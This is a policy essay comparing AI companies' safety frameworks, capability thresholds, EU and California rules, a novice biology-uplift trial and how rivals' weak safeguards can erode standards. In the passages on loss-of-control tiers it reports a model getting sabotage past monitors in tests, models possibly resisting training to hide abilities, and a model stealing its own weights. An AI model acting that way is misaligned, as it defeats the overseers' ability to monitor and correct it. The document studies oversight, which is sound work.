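Some developers keep a second list of dangers they don't yet know how to handle, such as OpenAI's research categories. Anthropic's list had one entry in March 2025, cyber operations. The company promised to keep testing for it but thought higher safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders would use the same abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 of its policy then dropped the category without settling whether those safeguards were needed. Such a list keeps attention on a problem, but it would be more useful with a deadline for the company to set a threshold or explain why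 none was needed.

Nobody can list an unforeseen ability, which is the best argument for some kind of general threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the pace of progress in predicting text is key to understanding advances in AI. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cyber security and mathematics emerge below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2.

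Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those scores. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If an untested ability appeared, a company with only domain thresholds would have nothing to trigger a response. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, a danger that isn't specific to any one domain.

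Perplexity would be a poor basis for choosing safeguards, though. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes that developers test on different data, that the score does not correspond to any task people care about, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed one of the largest recent gains in ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress, which seems about right.

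### Just below several lines

Suppose a company accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of four domains. If one model poses a 0.9% risk in every domain and another poses a 1.1% risk in biology and none elsewhere, only the second exceeds a threshold. But if the risks are independent, the first has a 3.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.991<sup>4</sup>), more than three times that of the second.

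A tier based on the highest grade has the same flaw, because a model with four grades just below the top still gets a middle tier. Someone has to add up the risks to notice the first model.

Anthropic comes closest to requiring this. In its Risk Reports, it must assess each threat separately, then the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. But for now the overall assessment has to rely heavily on judgement. Anterola and colleagues can add up the expected harm from different kinds of cyber attack, but many of their figures are assumed, and they found too little evidence to estimate a number for biology.

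Google DeepMind's tracked levels could help too, since they make the company respond before a model reaches the threshold for severe harm. frontierrisk calls this good practice and suggests that other developers consider it. But the framework has no rule that treats reaching both tracked levels as more serious than reaching only one.

### The comparison with biosafety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which work rather differently. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 describe laboratories, including their working practices, safety equipment and buildings. A separate scale of four risk groups describes the organisms. The two scales often match, but the level required also depends on the work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, American laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus.

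Biologists keep an organism's risk group separate from the biosafety level used to contain it. Anthropic's first policy combined the AI equivalents, which are what a model can do and how the company protects it. Anthropic later separated them, which made its scheme more like the system biologists use.

The comparison with biosafety levels fits the security of model weights quite well, but it fits deployment much less well. Sealed cabinets and filtered air contain many different organisms, just as good security keeps thieves from all of a model's dangerous capabilities. In deployment, however, an AI company sells access to its model and has to separate harmful uses from harmless ones, while a laboratory tries to keep an organism inside the building. Separating those uses usually requires different safeguards for different dangers, which a single set of tiers can't provide.

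Biologists also know more than AI developers about what they are containing, partly because many dangerous pathogens have already caused outbreaks. A stored organism's abilities stay the same, but a model's can change with further training or better software, so its grade may soon be out of date. Laboratories at biosafety level 4 already exist, whereas Anthropic never specified in full what ASL-4 would require.

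The two fields also differ in who assigns the level. Public health bodies publish guidance on organisms and laboratories, and each institution assesses its own work. American institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. An AI company writes its own scale, tests its own model and decides which level the model has reached. External reviewers may comment, as they do on some of Anthropic's reports, but they have no vote. AI companies could adopt the biosafety system's way of assigning levels whichever kind of threshold they use.

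### How much of the contrast remains

Few frameworks now fit either description neatly. They differ both in what triggers stronger safeguards and in how many safeguards the trigger affects:

| Framework or proposal | Trigger | What the developer strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A level for the whole model | All safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The highest score in four categories | Security; limits on release and development of the whole model |
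| Anthropic, 2025 | A threshold in one domain | A shared package, or only its security half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical in one category | Safeguards for that category and general security |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A tracked or critical level in one domain | Safeguards for that level and security for the weights |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One of four thresholds | The measures planned for that threshold |
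| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Perplexity and other tests | At the first limit, the ability to monitor models |

OpenAI already graded each category separately in 2023, so only Anthropic's first policy was close to a pure system of tiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups Anthropic's levels with Google DeepMind's as "risk tiers or equivalent". That is fair, because the old contrast between domain thresholds and broad tiers explains little about how the companies differ today. But the choice between one trigger and many is still open, as OpenAI's proposal shows.

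Grades also work well within a domain. According to METR, Microsoft rates a model's help with CBRN weapons as low, medium, high or critical. Medium means some help for an expert with a known threat, and critical includes making a known threat much easier for someone with little skill. A developer with a single threshold has nothing to report until a model crosses it, while several thresholds let it test each stage of its safeguards before the next and let outsiders see a model becoming more capable. Google DeepMind's tracked CBRN level provides some of this benefit. But each extra grade adds a boundary to argue about, and the meanings of "significant" and "severe" are already hard to settle.

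Tiers may also be useful for deciding who can use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks contain a lot about what developers must do as abilities grow, but little about who may obtain those abilities. It proposes access tiers based on the existing thresholds. Anterola and colleagues also account for access, multiplying a model's expected harm by a factor for how widely it is available. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for published weights. If limiting access to vetted users lowered the factor to 0.05 (an invented figure), the $290 million of added harm in the hacking example would fall to $14.5 million. Companies clearly think access matters, since both Astra and Argon first reached a limited group of users, but Anterola and colleagues have weaker evidence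 for this factor than for any other.

Little research directly compares the two designs, but the arguments favour a mixture. Domain thresholds should determine the filters and user checks, because these depend on the particular danger. Security, monitoring and isolating models during training protect against many dangers, including ones nobody has listed, so it makes sense to strengthen them for every highly capable model without waiting for it to fail a particular test. OpenAI moved in this direction after the Hugging Face breach.

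## What have laws and industry bodies already made common?

AI developers could standardise four things: the list of risk domains, how severe a harm must be to count, the tests, and the safeguards required when a test shows danger. Laws and industry bodies have done the most to standardise the list of domains. California has also set numerical thresholds for severity. Almost no law or industry body has standardised the tests or the safeguards, so two developers can follow every common rule and still treat the same model differently.

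### Voluntary commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. Four more companies joined later. The commitments set high-level objectives and left the details to each company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies by the time of the summit, as METR notes, so the summit mainly spread a format they were already using.

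In its December 2025 survey of twelve company policies, METR counted how many contained each of nine common elements:

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
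| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Every company promised safeguards and some kind of oversight, but fewer included the elements a threshold needs to be effective, such as drawing out a model's full abilities. The count is also dated, because Anthropic, one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, has since dropped its unconditional promise to do so.

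The policies only partly agreed on which risk domains to cover. METR lists biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research as the most common threats, but only six of the twelve policies include automated AI research. The policy from Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but not the kind of catastrophe most of the other policies address.

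### Partial agreement on cyber attacks

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It publishes technical reports on how to put the frameworks into practice. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), the first of these reports to cover a single domain, describes an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

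The members' own thresholds only partly support this consensus. Google DeepMind defines its cyber level without reference to inexperienced attackers or autonomy. The Forum listed a category for Anthropic that the company was only investigating, and Anthropic dropped it from its policy eleven days later. Meta has also since rewritten its thresholds.

The report identifies issues that the members have not settled. Several members describe the amount of help a model gives as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum suggests that they agree on a definition. Some refer to well-protected targets without agreeing on what counts as good protection. The frameworks also barely cover how much a model could help highly skilled, well-resourced hackers, who may be able to do the most damage.

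Forum members agree even less on tests. Of the nine public benchmarks in the Forum's partial list, seven appear in only one member's documents, and none appears in more than three members' documents. A shared benchmark would not be enough on its own, because one developer may give its model better hacking tools than another does. The Forum says this lack of standardisation makes results hard to compare. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as whether a model can find unknown software flaws, write complex malware or move through a network, but cannot yet say which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

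The Forum surveys possible safeguards without prescribing any particular set. Microsoft designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to be similarly open about tests, so that staff can adopt best-practice evaluations as these mature.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code must assess four risks for every such model:

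- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

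They must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list.

For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when a model will go beyond the highest tier reached so far. These forecasts would give regulators useful warning, but none of the three big companies' main frameworks requires them for every domain.

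The company then sets criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them and add a safety margin, which must allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and users who bypass the safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The company also has to judge the overall risk, which could be too high for a model that falls just below the limit in several domains.

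The code therefore standardises the argument a company must make, but each company chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk it will accept. The code does not set a number of deaths at which a risk becomes systemic, and a company may describe its estimate of a risk with a word such as "moderate".

The code has more detailed rules on who tests the model. After release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to or safer than one already assessed. Companies normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These rules let outsiders check a company's claims without requiring every company to use the same test.

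The code is most specific about security. Companies must protect their models against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with no prior access to the company. Such attackers nearly match the third of RAND's five classes. Companies must also guard against insiders, including an AI model that tries to steal its own weights. A model is exempt if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

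The experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's computing threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most capable, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the code, and it shows what a measurable tier could look like. In its cyber example, a model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would need security at RAND's level 3 before developing such a model, and would have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking functions.

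METR stresses that the code prescribes none of this and that the example safeguards may be too weak. But the example includes a test, a pass mark and matching safeguards, which few real frameworks do. Two companies that adopted it could compare their models if they also used the same challenges and tools.

### California's figures

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A clause quoted by METR requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The clause allows several tiers of thresholds but does not specify their levels.

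SB 53 does define a catastrophic risk, in a passage that xAI (2025) reproduces in its own framework. The developer's model must materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
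- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyber attack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far below those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If its "thousands" of people means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are at least 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. A biological attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law but not as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

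California's definition is narrow in other ways. It covers cyber attacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight, which corresponds to the second of the Forum's two thresholds. A model that helped a beginner carry out an attack that shut down several hospitals would probably cross the Forum's first threshold, but might fall outside California's definition because a person directed the attack. The definition also omits manipulation and does not treat automated AI research as a danger in itself. It counts only single incidents, so it excludes harm that builds up slowly.

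The duty to follow the framework may matter more than the duty to write it. Without such a law, a company that broke a voluntary commitment mostly risked criticism. California now requires large developers to keep their published commitments or change them. But developers choose the wording, so the law also gives them a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to break.

There is some evidence that companies' safety frameworks are vague, but it doesn't show why. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

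SB 53 could also give the Forum's work more influence. Another clause that METR quotes requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A report on what the largest developers agree about is an obvious source of such practices, and those developers would then help decide what they are expected to do under the law.

The four instruments differ in what they fix:

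| Instrument | Domains | Severity | Tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks in general | No figure | Required, but not specified | Required, but not specified |
| Frontier Model Forum's cyber report | Cyber, with two broad thresholds | No figure | A survey of methods | A survey of options |
| EU code | Four, plus any others the company finds | No figure | Standards of quality and access for outside evaluators | A minimum for security; otherwise "appropriate" measures |
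| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of model behaviour | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer |

### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how the company meets these laws. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one the company uses for the EU code. It combines California's severity figures with the EU's four risks, so it is a good test of how much a shared law changes a company's thresholds.

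| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | OpenAI's High threshold, with the added condition of substantial help to "small organizations" | OpenAI's Critical threshold, almost word for word |
| CBRN | Little more help than a search engine, or minor help to experts | OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry | OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry |
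| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None described | None described | None described |

For cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, the law changed the definition of severe harm but hardly changed the thresholds. OpenAI originally wrote its High and Critical thresholds for harms that would kill thousands of people, and it now uses nearly the same words for harms that would kill more than 50. If the thresholds were right for the original definition, they are probably too high for the new one. Alternatively, OpenAI may never have tied them closely to a number of deaths, in which case outsiders can learn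 less from the figures in both frameworks than it seems.

The CBRN category's title includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI gives the same reasons for this as in the Preparedness Framework. The lowest tier partly returns to the 2023 scorecard by roughly combining the old Low and Medium grades.

The tiers for loss of control are the most original. They partly overlap with the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for AI self-improvement, but they combine ability with stealth. A model that was a superhuman research scientist but hid nothing would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework, yet it would not clearly fit Tier 3. The Preparedness Framework treats the evasion of safeguards only as a research category, so these tiers fill a gap. Tier 3 also closely resembles the level for undetectable models that Google DeepMind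 removed from its framework in April 2026.

OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement. The tiers may need revision soon. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes got sabotage past them. That goes beyond what Tier 1 describes but isn't the reliable evasion that Tier 2 requires. A model can therefore fall between two tiers, and OpenAI has no stated rule for placing it.

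Manipulation is the clearest example of how little a shared list of domains can achieve. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and the EU code brought the subject back. But OpenAI describes no levels of ability for manipulation and says that its approach "remains exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with these risks better than testing before release. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts, but less so for a model that can change the mind of one important official in a private conversation.

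The code allows a company to use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four it names, which include manipulation. OpenAI's public document therefore seems to fall short of the code. The European AI Office receives an unredacted version, which may contain more, including the forecasts that the public text also lacks.

OpenAI may also need another cyber tier. The code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, and Tier 3 is almost identical to Critical. Unless OpenAI places Astra in a lower tier for legal purposes, it needs a fourth. A fourth tier would also distinguish Astra from a model that could do much more damage, since OpenAI's current cyber thresholds would put both at the same level.

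The Frontier Governance Framework also does not repeat OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical. It says more generally that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Since this is the framework OpenAI has designated under SB 53, California's duty to follow a published framework does not seem to cover the halt, so OpenAI's strictest promise is still voluntary.

### One word, four thresholds

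Developers outside the three companies compared here have borrowed much of the vocabulary, but the same word can mean quite different things. The table shows what four developers call "critical" in cyber security. The wording for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI is as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, and Meta's entry comes from version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | What counts as "critical" |
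|---|---|
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find new, valuable flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Microsoft | Meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert carry out new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
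| Meta | Could contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack even while in development, or would uniquely enable one after release in a way that safeguards cannot prevent |

A model that helped a beginner exploit major flaws could be critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI. At Meta, its grade would also depend on how the company planned to release it and whether safeguards could work. If a government asked all four companies to report their critical models, it could not sensibly combine their lists.

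### Meta's thresholds by outcome

Meta first names a catastrophe it wants to prevent, such as large-scale casualties from an automated attack on popular software. It then describes a scenario that could lead to it, the abilities a model would need, and tests for those abilities. Meta argues that the list of catastrophes will change more slowly than the models.

Meta lists an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria nearly match four of OpenAI's five. Meta also has no separate domain for manipulation, though it counts very large-scale fraud and scams as a cyber risk.

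For loss of control, Meta considers two ways human control might fail. Developers might no longer be able to judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because automated AI research produces new abilities faster than staff can test them, or they might no longer be able to monitor the model while it runs. Meta therefore treats automated AI research mainly as something that could make testing fail, while Google DeepMind gives it two capability levels of its own.

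Meta describes severity only in words, such as "large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss", but it is much more exact about tests. For two of its three cyber outcomes, Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, it stays in the lowest grade, "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it High and gives it realistic challenges. The model stays High if, for example, it completes an attack on a simulated corporate network in at least one of ten attempts without setting off the standard alarms.

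A 75% chance of at least one success in ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt, because 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.75. A model that succeeded on 2% of its attempts would therefore get Meta's lowest grade. The same model could pass nearly every challenge with the 200 attempts that Google DeepMind sometimes allows, and might well set off the alert. The two companies could disagree about a model even if they used identical challenges, because they count successes differently.

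Figures for safeguards are no easier to compare. As an example of what it might require before release, Meta says a model with dangerous biological abilities should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate against jailbreaks is not directly comparable with Meta's 40% threshold, because the requests, the jailbreaks and the subject all differ.

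### xAI's disappearing numbers

xAI used to have the simplest thresholds of any large developer. Under its framework of December 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. These were limits on a model's behaviour with its safeguards in place, so they worked quite differently from Google DeepMind's capability levels.

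The numerical limits were easy to check but not necessarily useful. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, about an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could pass while lying in 49% of cases, and honest answers to benchmark questions are weak evidence about whether it would sabotage its developers.

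Even a poor numerical limit can make a company easier to hold to account. When xAI released its programming model Grok Code Fast 1, it said the MASK results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. According to the same critique, xAI's rule contained no exception for programming models. Outsiders could spot the problem only because xAI had published an unconditional limit.

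xAI (2026) replaced that framework on 30 June. The new text adopts the EU code's four risks, including manipulation, and commits xAI to naming the attackers it must protect its models against, among them state-sponsored ones. This fits a prediction by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the EU code might influence expectations for AI developers around the world. But both numerical limits are gone, and xAI does not replace them with described levels of ability.

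xAI's framework does not specify what level of cyber ability would require stronger protection. This matters because xAI now says that frontier models can already provide "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyber attacks, and the Forum treats meaningful help to low-skilled attackers as a sign that a model has crossed a critical threshold. xAI does treat cyber attacks as a core risk and uses refusals, filters and monitoring against them.

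xAI's explanation of how it decides whether to accept the remaining risk includes two consecutive sentences that also appear word for word in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier. Both companies say that they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI describes tiers for three of the four categories, but xAI describes none.

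## What stands in the way of one set of thresholds for all developers?

Companies could agree on the wording of a threshold fairly easily, but they could still disagree about whether a given model had reached it, because they test models and handle uncertainty differently. A company that expects its rivals to ignore a threshold also has a reason not to commit to it.

### Same rule, different verdicts

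Even if every developer agreed that a model crosses the cyber threshold when it completes half of a fixed set of hacking tasks, two companies could apply that rule correctly and get different results for the same model. In a hypothetical case, one company gives the model a plain prompt, and it completes 30% of the tasks. Another spends a month writing software that lets the model plan, take notes and try again, and it completes 55%.

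Requiring "full effort" would not help much, because nobody knows how much of a model's ability the testers have failed to draw out. OpenAI uses the best supporting software available and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind promises "appropriate" software and computing time. A common threshold would have to specify a budget for staff time, computing power and tools.

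A shared set of thresholds would also have to specify whether testers may train the model further. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends further training especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since any user could then train them too. This training may still fail to reveal some abilities, because an advanced model might resist it to hide them.

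Companies could find out how much their tests matter by swapping them. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. They looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, and did not try to classify the models against capability thresholds. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned overall as its own, which suggests that such an exchange can produce results a company would not choose to advertise.

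The same design would work for thresholds. If each company tested both models, a gap that appeared in both sets of results would probably be a real difference between the models, while a gap in only one set would more likely come from the tests.

Even with better tests, a company can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once a model passes nearly every test, its score no longer shows how far its abilities extend, and the company has to decide what to do if it cannot rule the threshold out. All three companies faced this in biology in 2025, and Anthropic later faced it in AI research. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* describes two possible rules. A developer can compare the threshold with its best estimate of uplift or with the upper end of the range of plausible values. The second rule is more cautious. The largest public experiment on AI and laboratory biology shows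 that the choice of rule can determine whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do practical work, not just answer questions. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen biology requests.

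Participants worked without instructors or written protocols on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

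The models may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

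Suppose all developers had agreed that models cross the biology threshold when they double a novice's chance of success at a typical task. A company that used the best estimate, a factor of 1.4, would say the models were below the threshold. A company that used the upper end of the uncertainty range would say it could not rule out that they had crossed it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true figure is above 2. With the same data and the same threshold, the companies would disagree only about whether 13% is too high.

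The laboratory trial makes a very large effect on ordinary beginners unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025. But in Anthropic's own trial, access to Claude Opus 4, which was also among the models in the laboratory trial, more than doubled people's scores on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers would therefore have found a large uplift from Opus 4 if their common test had been written plans, and a small one or none if it had been laboratory work.

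But Hong and colleagues could not have settled whether any particular model had crossed a biology threshold, for several reasons:

- *Too few people succeeded.* The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate the internet group actually achieved, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation suggests that a 90% chance would take about 900 people.
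- *The models were mixed.* Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models, so the results do not apply to any single one.
- *Some steps were missing.* Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.
- *The users were ordinary.* About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might get more out of a model.

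Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also note that there is no agreement on how much uplift for novices is "meaningful". Even with an exact figure of 1.4, OpenAI would therefore not have known whether to rate a model High, nor Google DeepMind whether the added harm was severe.

Better trials could fix most of these problems, but they would be slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. Sharing the cost of such trials makes sense for developers. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund this one, though it had no authority over the design.

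### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Suppose developers solved the measurement problem and agreed on when a model crosses a threshold. They could still apply weaker safeguards by pointing to one another. Each of the three frameworks lets a company take other developers' models into account, but on different conditions:

| Developer | When rivals count | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
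| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards, or similar models have no better security | Accept more of the remaining misuse risk, or use less security than it recommends | No duty in the clause to announce this or to stay safer than the rival |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that category | Confirm the release rigorously, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
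| Anthropic | It argues that its models add little to risks that other companies already pose | Proceed although the risk from the whole industry is high | Publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to get governments to act; obtain approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest, but its framework contains another route to weaker safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to that judgement. The group could therefore accept less protection because of a rival's model without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

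Rivals' conduct can also require Anthropic to be more careful. The commitments in Appendix A of its policy mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if it cannot. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make this argument, it must match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

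These commitments don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That one company releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which case applies. If two companies adopted the commitment to match careful competitors, they could both be careful or both be careless without breaking it.

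### How two companies can lower each other's standards

Suppose companies A and B sell equally capable models, and 1,000 people a year seek help with an attack. Each person uses whichever model has the weaker safeguards. In the table, a safeguard "fails" when someone gets the help they want. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | A's safeguards fail | B's safeguards fail | People who get help |
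|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies are careful | 2% | 2% | 20 |
| B relaxes its safeguards | 2% | 10% | 100 |
| A matches B | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| B relaxes a little more | 10% | 11% | 110 |
| A matches B again | 11% | 11% | 110 |
| A alone returns to 2% | 2% | 11% | 110 |
| Both return to 2% | 2% | 2% | 20 |

When A first matches B, it can truthfully say it has added no risk, because everyone who wanted help was already using B's model. B's next step helps only ten more people, a 10% increase that B might call insignificant. If the companies repeated that increase ten times, about 2.6 times as many people would get help, without either company taking another large step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls this kind of comparison a slippery slope and warns that it could lead to exponential growth in risk.

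OpenAI's rule would slow this process. If A followed it, A would have to stay safer than B, perhaps with a failure rate of 9% instead of 10%. But that is still far worse than the 2% A started with.

A's argument also assumes that the people its safeguards stop would succeed with B's model. Suppose instead that people who fail with one model try the other, and that the two sets of safeguards fail independently. If A's safeguards fail 2% of the time and B's fail 10% of the time, about 118 people get help (1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%). If A weakens its safeguards to match B's, 190 people get help (1 − 0.90<sup>2</sup> = 19%). A's decision therefore helps 72 more people, even though B's model was already available. A company that cites a rival's weak safeguards should have evidence that the people its own safeguards stop would succeed elsewhere.

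The table also shows the best defence of these clauses. If A alone returns to strict safeguards, it bears the cost and may lose customers, but B still helps the same 110 people. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to stop, and Google DeepMind also says its safeguards depend on wide adoption.

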